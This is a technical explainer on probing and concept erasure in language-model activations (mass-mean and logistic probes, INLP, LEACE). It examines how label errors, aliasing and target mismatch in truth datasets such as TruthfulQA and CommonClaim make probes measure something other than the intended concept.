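# Probing and concept erasure when the labels do not match the concept

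## How probes and concept erasure are built from labels

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from the numbers a neural network computes internally. Concept erasure edits those numbers so that classifiers of a chosen kind can no longer recover the property. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network holds at some stage of its computation, and some hope that probes will reveal when a language model outputs a statement it internally represents as false. Researchers use erasure to keep a property like gender from influencing a decision, or to test whether a network relies on a property by removing it.

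For both probing and concept erasure, a researcher chooses a concept, the property to measure or remove, and gives each example a label, usually 1 or 0. The labels should match the concept, but neither technique includes a check that they do.

### Activations and labelled statements

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation, which can be thought of as a point in a space with one dimension per number. This space has 768 dimensions in BERT, an early language model from Google, and 4,096 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, both of which are used in the experiments in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026).

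The standard set-up for truth comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Marks and Tegmark filled in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and fed the sentences to Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They labelled "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" true and "The city of Baghdad is in China" false. They paired each city once with its own country and once with a wrong one, drawing the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true sentences. Otherwise a probe could have scored well just by learning that sentences ending in "China" tend to be true.

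They also had to decide which activation to use. They ran a model on a false statement, replaced single activations with those from a run on a true one, and measured how far its answer moved towards "TRUE". Activations over the end of the sentence mattered, and for the 13-billion-parameter model they chose layer 15 at the closing punctuation mark. One token earlier, over the last word, the activations sometimes clustered by the word itself. The result is a table with one row per statement, each containing a few thousand numbers and a label.

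### Two ways to fit a linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. The comparison fits especially well because training a probe leaves the network unchanged. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes misclassified 99% of validation images when applied to the raw input and 31% when applied to the deepest block they measured.

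A linear probe gives each activation *x* a score, *w·x + b*, where *w* is a vector of weights, called the probe's direction, and *b* is a constant. Keeping the probe linear limits how much computation it can do itself, so a probe that predicts the labels well indicates that the network already represents the information in a simple form.

Logistic regression is the usual way to choose *w*. It turns the score into a probability,

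p(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

and picks the *w* and *b* that minimise the average cross-entropy loss, −[y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))], over the examples, *y* being the label. The loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

The alternative needs no optimisation. Average the activations labelled true, average those labelled false, and subtract:

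θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

Marks and Tegmark call a probe with this direction a mass-mean probe.

The difference of class means and the direction found by logistic regression can disagree even when every label is right. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) uses four points, for another purpose, that show this. The positive examples are at (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the negative ones are at (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The first coordinate is an unrelated feature, and the second is that same feature plus or minus 1 according to the label. The difference of means is (0, 2), which points along the axis where the label makes a difference. Logistic regression instead tends towards (−1, 1), the best direction for reading off the label, because subtracting the first coordinate from the second cancels the unrelated feature and separates the classes perfectly.

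Marks and Tegmark make this argument with their own hypothetical data, and they also show how the methods are related. Scoring with θᵀΣ⁻¹x instead of θᵀx corrects for the overlap with other features, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class means. This scoring method is linear discriminant analysis, which dates from 1936. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, it gives the same direction as logistic regression.

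Mass-mean and logistic regression probes classified statements about equally well on the larger LLaMA-2 models, but their directions could differ in how much they changed a model's answers. Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the activations of false statements to see whether the model would start to treat them as true. With probes trained on the city sentences and tested on Spanish translations, the mass-mean direction closed 77% of the gap between the 13-billion-parameter model's answers to false and true statements, while the logistic regression direction closed 13%. In the 70-billion-parameter model the figures were 58% and 55%, so the mass-mean direction's large advantage did not hold in both models.

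### Accuracy and AUROC

When a linear probe has more input dimensions than training examples, it can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Alain and Bengio warn that the probe's measurements would then be meaningless. Researchers therefore score probes on examples not used in training. Marks and Tegmark train on a random 80% of a dataset and test on the remaining 20%, or on a different dataset.

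Accuracy is the share of test examples on which the probe's verdict agrees with the label. It requires a cut-off on the score, and it depends on how common each class is: where 90% of the labels are "true", a constant guess gets 90%. The AUROC avoids both problems. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half, or as He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write it,

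AUROC = Pr[s(x⁺) > s(x⁻)] + ½ Pr[s(x⁺) = s(x⁻)].

A score unrelated to the labels has an expected AUROC of 0.5 whatever the class balance. An AUROC of 1 means every positive outranks every negative, and 0 means the reverse. In the four-point example, the difference-of-means probe gives scores proportional to 2 and 0 for the positives, and 0 and −2 for the negatives. Three of the four positive–negative pairs are in the right order and one is tied, so the AUROC is 0.875. The best cut-off classifies three of the four points correctly.

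### Erasure by repeated projection

If a probe's direction carries the information about the labels, the obvious way to erase that information is to flatten the activations along it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, built a method on this idea, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Train a linear classifier to predict the labels. Take its direction *w* and remove from each activation its component along *w*:

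x′ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w.

Removing a classifier's direction from the activations makes that classifier useless, because it then gives every example the same score. The method then trains a new classifier on the edited activations, removes its direction too, and repeats these steps until no new classifier does better than guessing.

The four points show why the repetition is necessary. Removing the logistic regression direction (−1, 1) projects them onto the diagonal, with the positives at (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) and the negatives at (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). The positives are still higher on average, so a second classifier beats chance. A second round removes that classifier's direction too, which moves every point to the origin because the data has only two dimensions.

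Ravfogel and colleagues tried INLP on gender in GloVe, a set of word vectors. A linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy before erasure and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Each round deletes at least one dimension, along with any other information stored there. When Belrose and colleagues used INLP to erase part-of-speech tags from BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier still predicted the tags better than always guessing the most common one.

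Much of this deletion is avoidable. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, projected out a single direction, the difference between the class means, and got about the same protection against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of INLP. They showed this experimentally, and the proof came later with LEACE.

### LEACE and the equal-means condition

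In least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), activations *linearly guard* the labels if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when every label class has the same mean activation. This is equivalent to every coordinate of the activation having zero covariance with the labels, and to every linear score having the same average in each class.

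The first half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, the average prediction is the prediction at the class mean. If all the class means coincide, this bound is the loss of a constant guess, so no linear predictor can do better than the best constant guess. For the converse, suppose the means differ and start from the best constant guess under cross-entropy. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights is proportional to the gap between the means, so a small step in the weights lowers the loss, which means the labels are not guarded.

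The covariance condition is the same fact in other notation. With two classes, and *p* the share of positive labels,

Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ⁺ − μ⁻),

where X is the activation and Z the label. The vector that an eraser has to neutralise is therefore the direction of the mass-mean probe, up to scale.

Many edits make the means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance, among all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift):

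r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ).

Here μ is the mean of the activations. W, the pseudoinverse of the square root of their covariance matrix, is the whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that covary with the labels in the whitened space, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. From right to left, the formula centres the activation, whitens it, keeps the part that covaries with the labels, unwhitens that part and subtracts it from the original.

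For two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, now taken over all the data together, this simplifies. Writing δ for μ⁺ − μ⁻,

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction is the reading of a covariance-corrected probe, and LEACE subtracts that amount along the difference of means. It uses both directions from the four-point example, one to read and one to edit:

| Activation | Label | After one INLP round | After removing the difference of means | After LEACE |
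|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | positive | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | positive | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | negative | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, −2) | negative | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Removing the difference of means sets the second coordinate to zero, a mean squared change of 2. LEACE rebuilds the second coordinate from the first, a change of 1. INLP, run to completion, moves every point to the origin, a change of 3. On real activations from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase the 18 part-of-speech tags, while INLP had removed 360. Once fitted, the map can be applied to any new activation, labeled or not.

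### What the guarantee leaves out

Two classes can have the same mean but different distributions. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of the plane, with opposite corners sharing a label. If the clusters are balanced, both classes average to the centre and no linear predictor can use the points to predict the label. But a classifier with four output classes can identify the quadrant, which determines the label. In the paper's experiments on BERT, after a linear eraser had removed gender, classifiers with four to eight outputs that were trained to recover it did so fully.

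Ordinary nonlinear classifiers can also recover a concept after linear erasure. Ravfogel and colleagues recovered gender from INLP-edited word vectors with 85% accuracy using a network with one hidden layer. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) note in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that closed-form linear erasers such as LEACE have the same weakness. This matters because the layers after an edited activation are also nonlinear. Akbari and colleagues used a stronger eraser that reduced nonlinear classifiers to roughly chance accuracy, but it also lowered accuracy on the task the activations were meant to serve, by an amount that varied with the model and dataset.

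LEACE estimates its means and covariances from a sample, and He and colleagues point out that its guarantee of guardedness holds on that sample but not automatically on unseen data. A logistic regression probe refitted on the same sample will output a constant and get an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This follows from the algebra, so it is not evidence that the erasure worked on other data.

The theorem concerns convex losses, but people mostly report accuracy or AUROC, which can be above chance even when the labels are linearly guarded. Suppose an erased activation is a single number, with four positive examples at 1, 1, 1 and −3 and four negative ones all at 0. Both classes have mean 0, so the labels are linearly guarded. But a cut-off at 0.5 classifies seven of the eight correctly, and the AUROC of the raw number is 0.75. A search for the best threshold would find that cut-off, but logistic regression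 would not, since no weight on the number lowers its loss. INLP's original definition of guarding uses accuracy, so "linearly guarded" means slightly different things in the two papers.

### The label column

The labels are the only information about the concept that the methods and metrics above use. Logistic regression uses them in its loss, and the difference of means uses them to split the examples into two groups. Accuracy and AUROC compare scores with them. LEACE uses them only in the covariance that determines P. If the labels instead recorded whether each sentence has an even number of letters, every formula and proof would still hold, with that property in place of the original one.

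The label column can come from a database, a calculation or automatic tagging software. The countries in Marks and Tegmark's city sentences came from Geonames, a geographical database. The INLP experiment labeled words "male-biased" or "female-biased" by how far each word vector pointed along the line from "she" to "he". When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from LLaMA and Pythia language models, the training text had no grammatical annotation, so they tagged it automatically with a software library, spaCy. LEACE therefore provably removed the linear trace of spaCy's tags, up to the limits just described.

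## Three ways in which labels and concepts come apart

A column of truth labels can fail in three ways. Some of the labels may be wrong. They may all be right but coincide with some other property, so researchers cannot tell from the data which of the two a probe has found. Or the labels may correctly record what is true when the researcher wants to know what a model believes. In each case, a probe can score well while measuring something other than the intended concept. Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others.

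### Label error, aliasing and target mismatch

*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators labelled the sentence "Camels store water in twin bags called humps" as true, although the humps hold fat. A label that is wrong about the concept is a label error. Some label errors are random, such as misclicks, which are unrelated to the activation among statements with the same truth value. Popular misconceptions produce systematic errors, because people get the same sorts of statement wrong and a language model may well represent those statements similarly. Random and systematic errors affect a fitted direction differently, but the basic remedy for both is to compare the labels with a better source, such as an encyclopedia for the camel sentence, and correct or drop the wrong ones.

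In aliasing, every label is correct but also fits another property, so checking the labels against an encyclopedia would not help. In the city sentences of Marks and Tegmark, the property "this city and this country belong together" always agrees with truth. Ten times as many sentences from the same template would not separate the two properties, but adding the word "not" does. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" names a matching pair and is false.

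A simple model shows why adding negated sentences works. Let *t* be +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and let *a* be +1 for matching pairs and −1 for the rest. Suppose the activation is *t*u + *a*v plus unrelated variation, with u and v fixed vectors. In the plain sentences *a* = *t*, so the difference between the class means is 2(u + v), which mixes truth with matching. In the negated sentences *a* = −*t*, so the difference is 2(u − v). In an equal mixture of the two, the matching term averages out within each class, leaving 2u. For this reason, Marks and Tegmark built a negated version of their city dataset and trained some probes on both versions together.

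In target mismatch, the labels correctly record something other than the concept the researcher wants to measure, and they may have no alias. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". This is false, but a language model whose training text never mentioned Bissau has no information either way, and another model might have learned the wrong country. A more accurate map or a negated sentence would add information only about geography. A researcher who wants to measure the model's beliefs needs evidence about the model, such as its own answers, and a way to represent statements it has no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a third class for such statements and filled it with sentences about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

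Labels can also fail to match concepts that have nothing to do with beliefs. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's reasoning on a mathematics problem would end in a correct answer. The label "incorrect" covers failures on problems the model cannot solve, failures that another try would have fixed, and failures caused by a single step. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe predicted a correct answer for 81% of the failures caused by a single step and 47% of those that another try would have fixed. To distinguish these kinds of failure, Subhnil and colleagues had to make new labels by restarting the model from many intermediate points and counting how often it still reached the right answer.

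Whether a label is an error depends on which concept the researcher has in mind. The camel label is an error if the concept is what is true of camels, but not if it is what most people believe about them. Researchers therefore have to decide what a dataset's labels are meant to record before they can count its errors, and truth datasets differ in this respect more than you would expect from their names.

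### Where truth labels come from

Templates filled from a database give the cleanest labels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used them for the locations of cities, the medical uses of drugs and the definitions of words. The labels go wrong when the database contains an error or when a sentence is ambiguous, for example because two countries each have a city of the same name. Templates also carry a greater risk of aliasing, since sentences built to one pattern tend to share more than their truth value.

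Annotators can label a much wider range of statements. For CommonClaim, Casper and colleagues had GPT-3 produce 20,000 statements from prompts such as "A weird fact:", and contractors labelled each one true, false or neither. The instructions defined "reasonably true" as meaning that "a typical adult would find this to be accurate", and told contractors to choose "neither" for opinions, vague claims and facts that are not common knowledge. This standard suited Casper and colleagues because they wanted a classifier for *obvious* falsehoods, but they warn that it differs from truth. Contractors can label a misconception like the camel one as true, and they labelled the statement that the blue whale is the largest animal ever to have lived as "neither", because too few people know it.

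Two contractors labelled each statement. They agreed on 60.5% of the statements. On 27.7%, only one of them chose "neither", and on 11.7%, one said true and the other false. These figures are not error rates, because two people can agree on a misconception, and when they disagree one of them may be right.

Marks and Tegmark later used 4,450 CommonClaim statements as a true/false test set, one of several whose statements they describe as sometimes ambiguous or controversial. This kind of reuse can create label errors even if the labels stay the same, because labels that correctly record common knowledge are sometimes wrong when used as labels for truth.

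*TruthfulQA* (2021), the best-known dataset in the field, uses the opposite standard. It counts an answer as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote its 817 questions, in 38 categories including health, law and finance, so that some people would answer them falsely because of a misconception. They tested early questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it reliably answered correctly, which left 437, then used what they had learned to write another 380. The true reference answers come from Wikipedia or another listed source. For the false ones, they also searched the internet for misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories. For example, the true answers about Walt Disney's body are that it was cremated, and the false ones are that it is frozen or buried under Disneyland. Labels based on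 common knowledge would differ from TruthfulQA's labels most on the kind of statement that TruthfulQA contains.

Lin and colleagues count an answer that a model writes itself as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts as truthful. If a probe were trained on answers graded this way, its positive examples would include evasions. That is fine if the probe is meant to measure whether a model avoids falsehood, but odd if it is meant to measure truth.

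Lin and colleagues checked TruthfulQA's labels against the judgment of two outsiders. The first, a researcher, saw one true and one false answer to each of 100 random questions and disagreed with the reference on 7. The second answered 250 questions with access to the internet, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers false. They suspect that the outsiders made some of the mistakes, which would put the real error rate lower. But the rate could also be higher, because with only 100 questions the 95% interval around 7% runs from roughly 3% to 14%.

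*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) gives a much larger number. It rechecked all 817 TruthfulQA questions and updated 238 entries, or 29%. The updates add missing correct answers and replace outdated ones, so this is not a rate of wrong labels either. For example, the revised list adds Dallas and Chicago to the cities with more rainfall than Seattle. A missing answer leaves the existing labels correct, but it can mislead anyone who grades new answers against the list. *HalluLens* (2025) also warns of wrong or outdated reference answers in TruthfulQA.

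Language models now supply truth labels too. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of deception probes, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 100 true and 100 false statements in each of several categories. Each label records whether Claude was asked for a true or a false statement, so the label is wrong if Claude is mistaken about the fact. If the probed model has learned the same mistake from similar training text, the error will be systematic and hard to notice.

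Other models grade existing answers. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 to judge TruthfulQA answers, and it matched human verdicts 90–96% of the time. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) breaks down a grader's rejections on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. A third person answered 1,000 questions whose answers two others had already agreed on, and a ChatGPT grader marked 56 of the third person's answers wrong. On inspection, 15 of the 56 were the grader's mistakes, 7 were incomplete answers and 6 contradicted the source the person cited. The question or the reference answer may be at fault in the other 28, or 2.8% of the 1,000 questions. The inspection covered only rejected answers, so it gives no estimate of how often the grader accepted a wrong one.

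Automatic graders depend heavily on the reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) tested them on mathematics problems whose answers a rule-based program can check. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the program and 1 is perfect agreement, DeepSeek v3 scored 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. A grader that good at matching will also reproduce any mistake in the reference answer in every label based on it.

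### Guessing TruthfulQA's labels from the wording

TruthfulQA's true and false answers also look different, and correcting wrong answers would not fix this. The original multiple-choice version set one correct answer against several incorrect ones, many of which were paraphrases of each other. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden, using tricks such as picking the odd one out.

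TruthfulQA's creators responded in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* with a version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer, similar in format and length where possible. Nearly all the models they tested scored higher on the new version than on the old one. If the models had been exploiting the extra options, the old version should have been easier, so the earlier scores were probably sound. *Truth Neurons* (2025), a study of model internals, adopted the new version because of the shortcut in the old one. A probe might still exploit a shortcut that models do not use when answering questions, because it is trained to find whatever predicts the labels.

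The two-choice version has its own shortcut. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on half of the answer pairs without the questions, and it picked the correct answer in 83% of the other half. Some of this accuracy could come from knowledge, since a model can recognise "Walt Disney's body was cremated after his death" as true without seeing the question.

*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) removed that possibility by reducing each answer to six numbers: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it has, how much it hedges, its length in words, the average length of its tokens, and how varied its vocabulary is. Logistic regression on these numbers distinguished true answers from false ones in held-out pairs with 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715. Without the negation features, the AUROC fell to 0.592. According to the paper's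 project page, 25% of true answers and 6% of false ones open with a negation. Namjoo and colleagues point out that this difference is partly natural, because the right reply to a question built on a misconception is often "No", but a probe can exploit it just as easily as one caused by careless dataset design.

These cues are weaker than an exact alias, since the best linear combination of them still gets about three answers in ten wrong. The problem is worse in other datasets. In HaluEval QA, a collection of correct and made-up answers, the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, and the same six features reach an AUROC of 0.973. Another benchmark, HaluBench, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples unchanged from HaluEval QA, so those examples have the same problem.

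Namjoo and colleagues also tried to reduce these cues in TruthfulQA. They repeatedly removed the pair that most reinforced the cues, until 476 of the 790 pairs remained and the AUROC of the six features had dropped to 0.528. They then tested classifiers on new questions with the cues reversed, so that the false answer had the negation, the hedging and the extra length. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on all of TruthfulQA got 26.7% of these right, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had largely learned the style. Training on the remaining pairs instead raised its accuracy to 45.0%, still below chance. Accuracy rose significantly for only five of the nine kinds of classifier.

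Filtering out known cues can leave others behind. Chandak and colleagues found this with GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of the common-sense benchmark HellaSwag. A classifier trained only on the answer options got 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag.

### Agreement with a label and construct validity

Suppose 7% of the labels in a test set are wrong. A probe that tracked truth perfectly would score 93%, while a probe that tracked the annotators' opinions, including their mistakes, would score 100%, so a researcher who compared only accuracy would choose the wrong probe.

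Psychologists faced this problem long before probes existed, because they cannot check a test of intelligence or anxiety against a direct observation of either. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such an attribute a construct. They argued that when no single criterion defines the construct, a test must be justified by a network of predictions about how its scores relate to other measurements and change with circumstances. Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence supports reading the scores as measurements of the construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied the idea to machine learning. They separate a construct, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending, from its operationalisation, the procedure used to measure it. In a truth probe, the labels and the trained probe are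 both operationalisations of truth, and accuracy measures how well they agree.

Campbell and Fiske (1959) describe two requirements for a valid measure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Convergent validity requires that different methods of measuring the same construct agree. Discriminant validity requires that a measure not agree too closely with measures of other constructs. Their matrix shows the correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods, which helps researchers tell whether two scores agree because they share a trait or because they share a method. They also distinguish validity from reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods.

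Two CommonClaim contractors following the same instructions use very similar methods, so their 60.5% agreement is evidence about reliability. Casper and colleagues provide a better test of convergence by comparing the human labels with labels from ChatGPT-3.5. The two sets agreed on 54% of the statements, compared with about 39% expected by chance given their overall proportions of true, false and neither. That is weak convergence even on the question of what is common knowledge. The comparison does not show which set is less accurate, and a newer model might do better than one from 2023.

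Discriminant validity is harder to establish because it requires data in which the constructs can differ. In Marks and Tegmark's plain city sentences, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. A probe that tracked only this probability would have the same correlation with the labels and look like a good truth probe. Testing it on the negated sentences would expose the problem, because its correlation with the labels there would be −0.63. A random split of the plain sentences into training and test sets would never reveal this.

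Factual labels record whether a statement is true, which can differ from whether the model believes it. Where the model is mistaken, the output of a valid belief probe must differ from the label, so high accuracy on those statements is evidence against the probe's validity.

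## What a probe learns from wrong labels

When a fifth of a probe's training labels are wrong, the probe can still be right about every new example, or it can reproduce every mistake. The outcome depends on whether the activations contain something that predicts which labels are wrong, how strongly they represent it, and how freely the probe can use it, so you can't predict the outcome from the error rate alone.

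### Random errors shorten the difference of means

Write C for the concept and Z for the label, both 0 or 1. Suppose annotators mark a share r0 of the negatives as positive and a share r1 of the positives as negative. Within each class, suppose that which examples they get wrong has nothing to do with the activation X. The average label is then r0 among negatives and 1 − r1 among positives, whatever the activation:

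E[Z | X, C] = r0 + (1 − r0 − r1) C.

The constant r0 drops out of a covariance, so

Cov(X, Z) = (1 − r0 − r1) Cov(X, C).

The errors shrink the covariance without changing its direction. The difference of class means is proportional to this covariance, so its direction doesn't change either. Each labelled group is now a mixture of true and false statements, and its mean lies on the line between the two original means. If half the statements are true and annotators flip 20% of the labels each way, the group labelled true is 80% true and the other group is 20% true, so the difference of means shrinks to 0.6 of its original length. The direction reverses only if r0 + r1 exceeds 1, when the labels are worse than random guesses.

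van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, derive this for equal flip rates. They show that the least-squares direction also changes only in length, because the correction it applies uses the covariance of the activations, which does not involve the labels. Papers on label noise, such as *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), call flips symmetric when r0 = r1, class-conditional when the rates depend on the class, and instance-dependent when they also depend on the example.

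Random errors still increase the number of examples a probe needs, because they shrink the gap between the means but not the scatter of the activations. Estimating the direction equally well takes roughly 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many examples when 20% of labels are flipped, and 25 times as many at 40%. Unequal flip rates also move the cut-off. If annotators label 40% of true statements false but never label a false one true, a classifier that predicts their labels will answer "true" only where at least 83% of statements are true.

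This does not change how the probe ranks examples. If a probe's AUROC on the concept is A, its AUROC on the noisy labels is ½ + k(A − ½), where k is the factor by which the difference of means shrinks. A perfect truth probe would therefore have an AUROC of 0.8 on a balanced test set with 20% random flips, and no other probe could be expected to beat it. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) recounts the general result that optimising AUROC on corrupted labels gives the same scorer as optimising it on clean ones. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) shows that the same holds for balanced error, the average of the error rates in the two classes.

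### Systematic errors turn it

Now write the label as the concept plus an error, Z = C + E, with E equal to −1, 0 or 1. Then

Cov(X, Z) = Cov(X, C) + Cov(X, E).

For random flips, the last term is −(r0 + r1) Cov(X, C), which lies along the concept's direction. If the errors depend on another feature that the activations represent, the last term also has a component along that feature's direction, and the probe's direction shifts towards it.

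Suppose annotators label 1,000 statements as true or false according to what people believe. Of these statements, 400 are true and believed, 100 are true and disbelieved, 100 are false and believed, and 400 are false and disbelieved, so 200 labels are wrong. Truth T is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and human belief B is +1 for believed statements and −1 for disbelieved ones. The activation is (aT, B), where *a* measures how strongly the network represents truth compared with belief.

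Of the 500 statements labelled true, 400 are true and 100 are false, so T averages 0.6 and the mean activation is (0.6a, 1). The mean for the statements labelled false is (−0.6a, −1), so the difference is (1.2a, 2). If the annotators had mislabelled a random 20% instead, the difference would have been (1.2a, 0.72). The truth component is the same in both cases, so making the errors systematic only increases the belief component.

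A true but disbelieved statement has the activation (*a*, −1) and a score of 1.2*a*² − 2. For the same labels, the probe's predictions depend on *a*. When *a* is below about 1.29, the score is negative, and the predictions match all 1,000 labels but are correct for 80% of the statements. When *a* is above 1.29, the predictions are correct for all the statements but differ from 200 of the training labels.

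Correct labels would lower the threshold to 0.77. The difference would then be (2a, 1.2), and the probe would still misjudge the disbelieved truths when *a* is below that value. Correcting a random half of the wrong labels would put the threshold at exactly 1. Kumar, Tan and Sharma have proved more generally that correct labels do not stop a probe from using correlated features.

Researchers do not usually know *a*, and ordinary preprocessing can change it. For example, rescaling each coordinate to the same variance sets *a* to 1 here, so a difference-of-means probe that followed truth at *a* = 2 would follow belief afterward.

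### Logistic regression on the same statements

For logistic regression without regularisation, *a* makes no difference in this example. The belief coordinate alone predicts every label, so weights of (0, c) bring the cross-entropy loss arbitrarily close to zero as c grows. Any weights that contradict a label have a loss of at least 0.69 on that statement, whatever their size. The fitted probe therefore follows belief and classifies 80% of the statements correctly. Representing truth ten times as strongly would not help, since logistic regression can use a tenth of the weight. Correcting only some of the wrong labels does not help much either, because the probe predicts the majority label at each of the four possible activations. Its predictions for the statements where belief and truth differ change only once more than half of their labels are right.

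Real activations are noisier than this. Suppose the second coordinate is B plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation *s*, while the first is still exactly aT. Truth now helps to predict the labels, because people believe 80% of the true statements. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a statement carries the label "true" are

T ln 4 + 2x₂ / s²,

where x₂ is the second coordinate and ln 4 is the log-odds of 80%. This is linear in the activation, so logistic regression finds it given enough data. A true but disbelieved statement with the typical reading x₂ = −1 scores 1.39 − 2/s², which is positive once *s* exceeds about 1.2.

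| Noise in the belief coordinate (s) | Agreement with the labels | Accuracy about truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 80% |
| 1 | 89% | 84% |
| 2 | 81% | 94% |

The formula for the score still doesn't include *a*. Logistic regression responds to how cleanly the activations represent each property, while the difference of means responds to how strongly they represent it.

Regularisation moves logistic regression towards the difference of means. The usual L2 version adds a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the average loss, which keeps the weights small. For small weights the loss is nearly linear, and minimising a linear loss with this penalty gives the average of label times activation, which is the difference-of-means direction when the classes are balanced. van Rooyen and colleagues prove that a strong enough penalty has this effect for any smooth loss of this type. In the noise-free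 example with *a* = 2, the probe switches from belief to truth at λ ≈ 0.40. The default in the scikit-learn library amounts to λ = 0.001 for 1,000 examples, so a researcher who kept it would get a belief probe. With *a* = 1 no penalty would help, because the difference of means also follows belief. Stopping training early has a similar effect to the penalty, because the first gradient step from zero weights points along the difference of means.

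Random label flips can also change the direction that logistic regression learns, although they cannot change the direction of the difference of means. The logistic loss is larger the further a mislabelled example lies on the wrong side, so a few flips among outlying activations can shift the learned direction. This does not happen if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, because everything off the best direction is then unrelated to both the concept and the flips. But Long and Servedio constructed a dataset in 2010 on which any nonzero rate of random flips reduces such classifiers to guessing. When van Rooyen and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a close relative of logistic regression, on 800 examples from this dataset, its average error on clean test data was 21% at a flip rate of 20% and 42% at 40%. The difference-of-means classifier made no errors at either rate.

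That dataset has three distinct points, all of them positive, and the failure disappears if the classifier has a constant term. It shows that logistic regression has no general guarantee, but it is little evidence of how often the problem arises. On the standard iris dataset, with 40% of labels flipped, the support vector machine's error was 35% and the difference-of-means classifier's was 13%. But the robust method can also do worse. On one of the other datasets, with no labels flipped, its error was 19%, against 5% for the support vector machine.

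### When a probe beats its labels

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account of when a model improves on imperfect labels. They assume squared error, unlimited data and a linear fit to fixed activations. Split the label error into a part that the probe can reproduce as a linear function of the activation and a part that it cannot. Then

probe's error = floor + reproducible part,

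labels' error = reproducible part + irreproducible part,

where each part is a mean square and the floor is the error of a probe trained on correct labels. The probe beats its labels exactly when the irreproducible part is larger than the floor.

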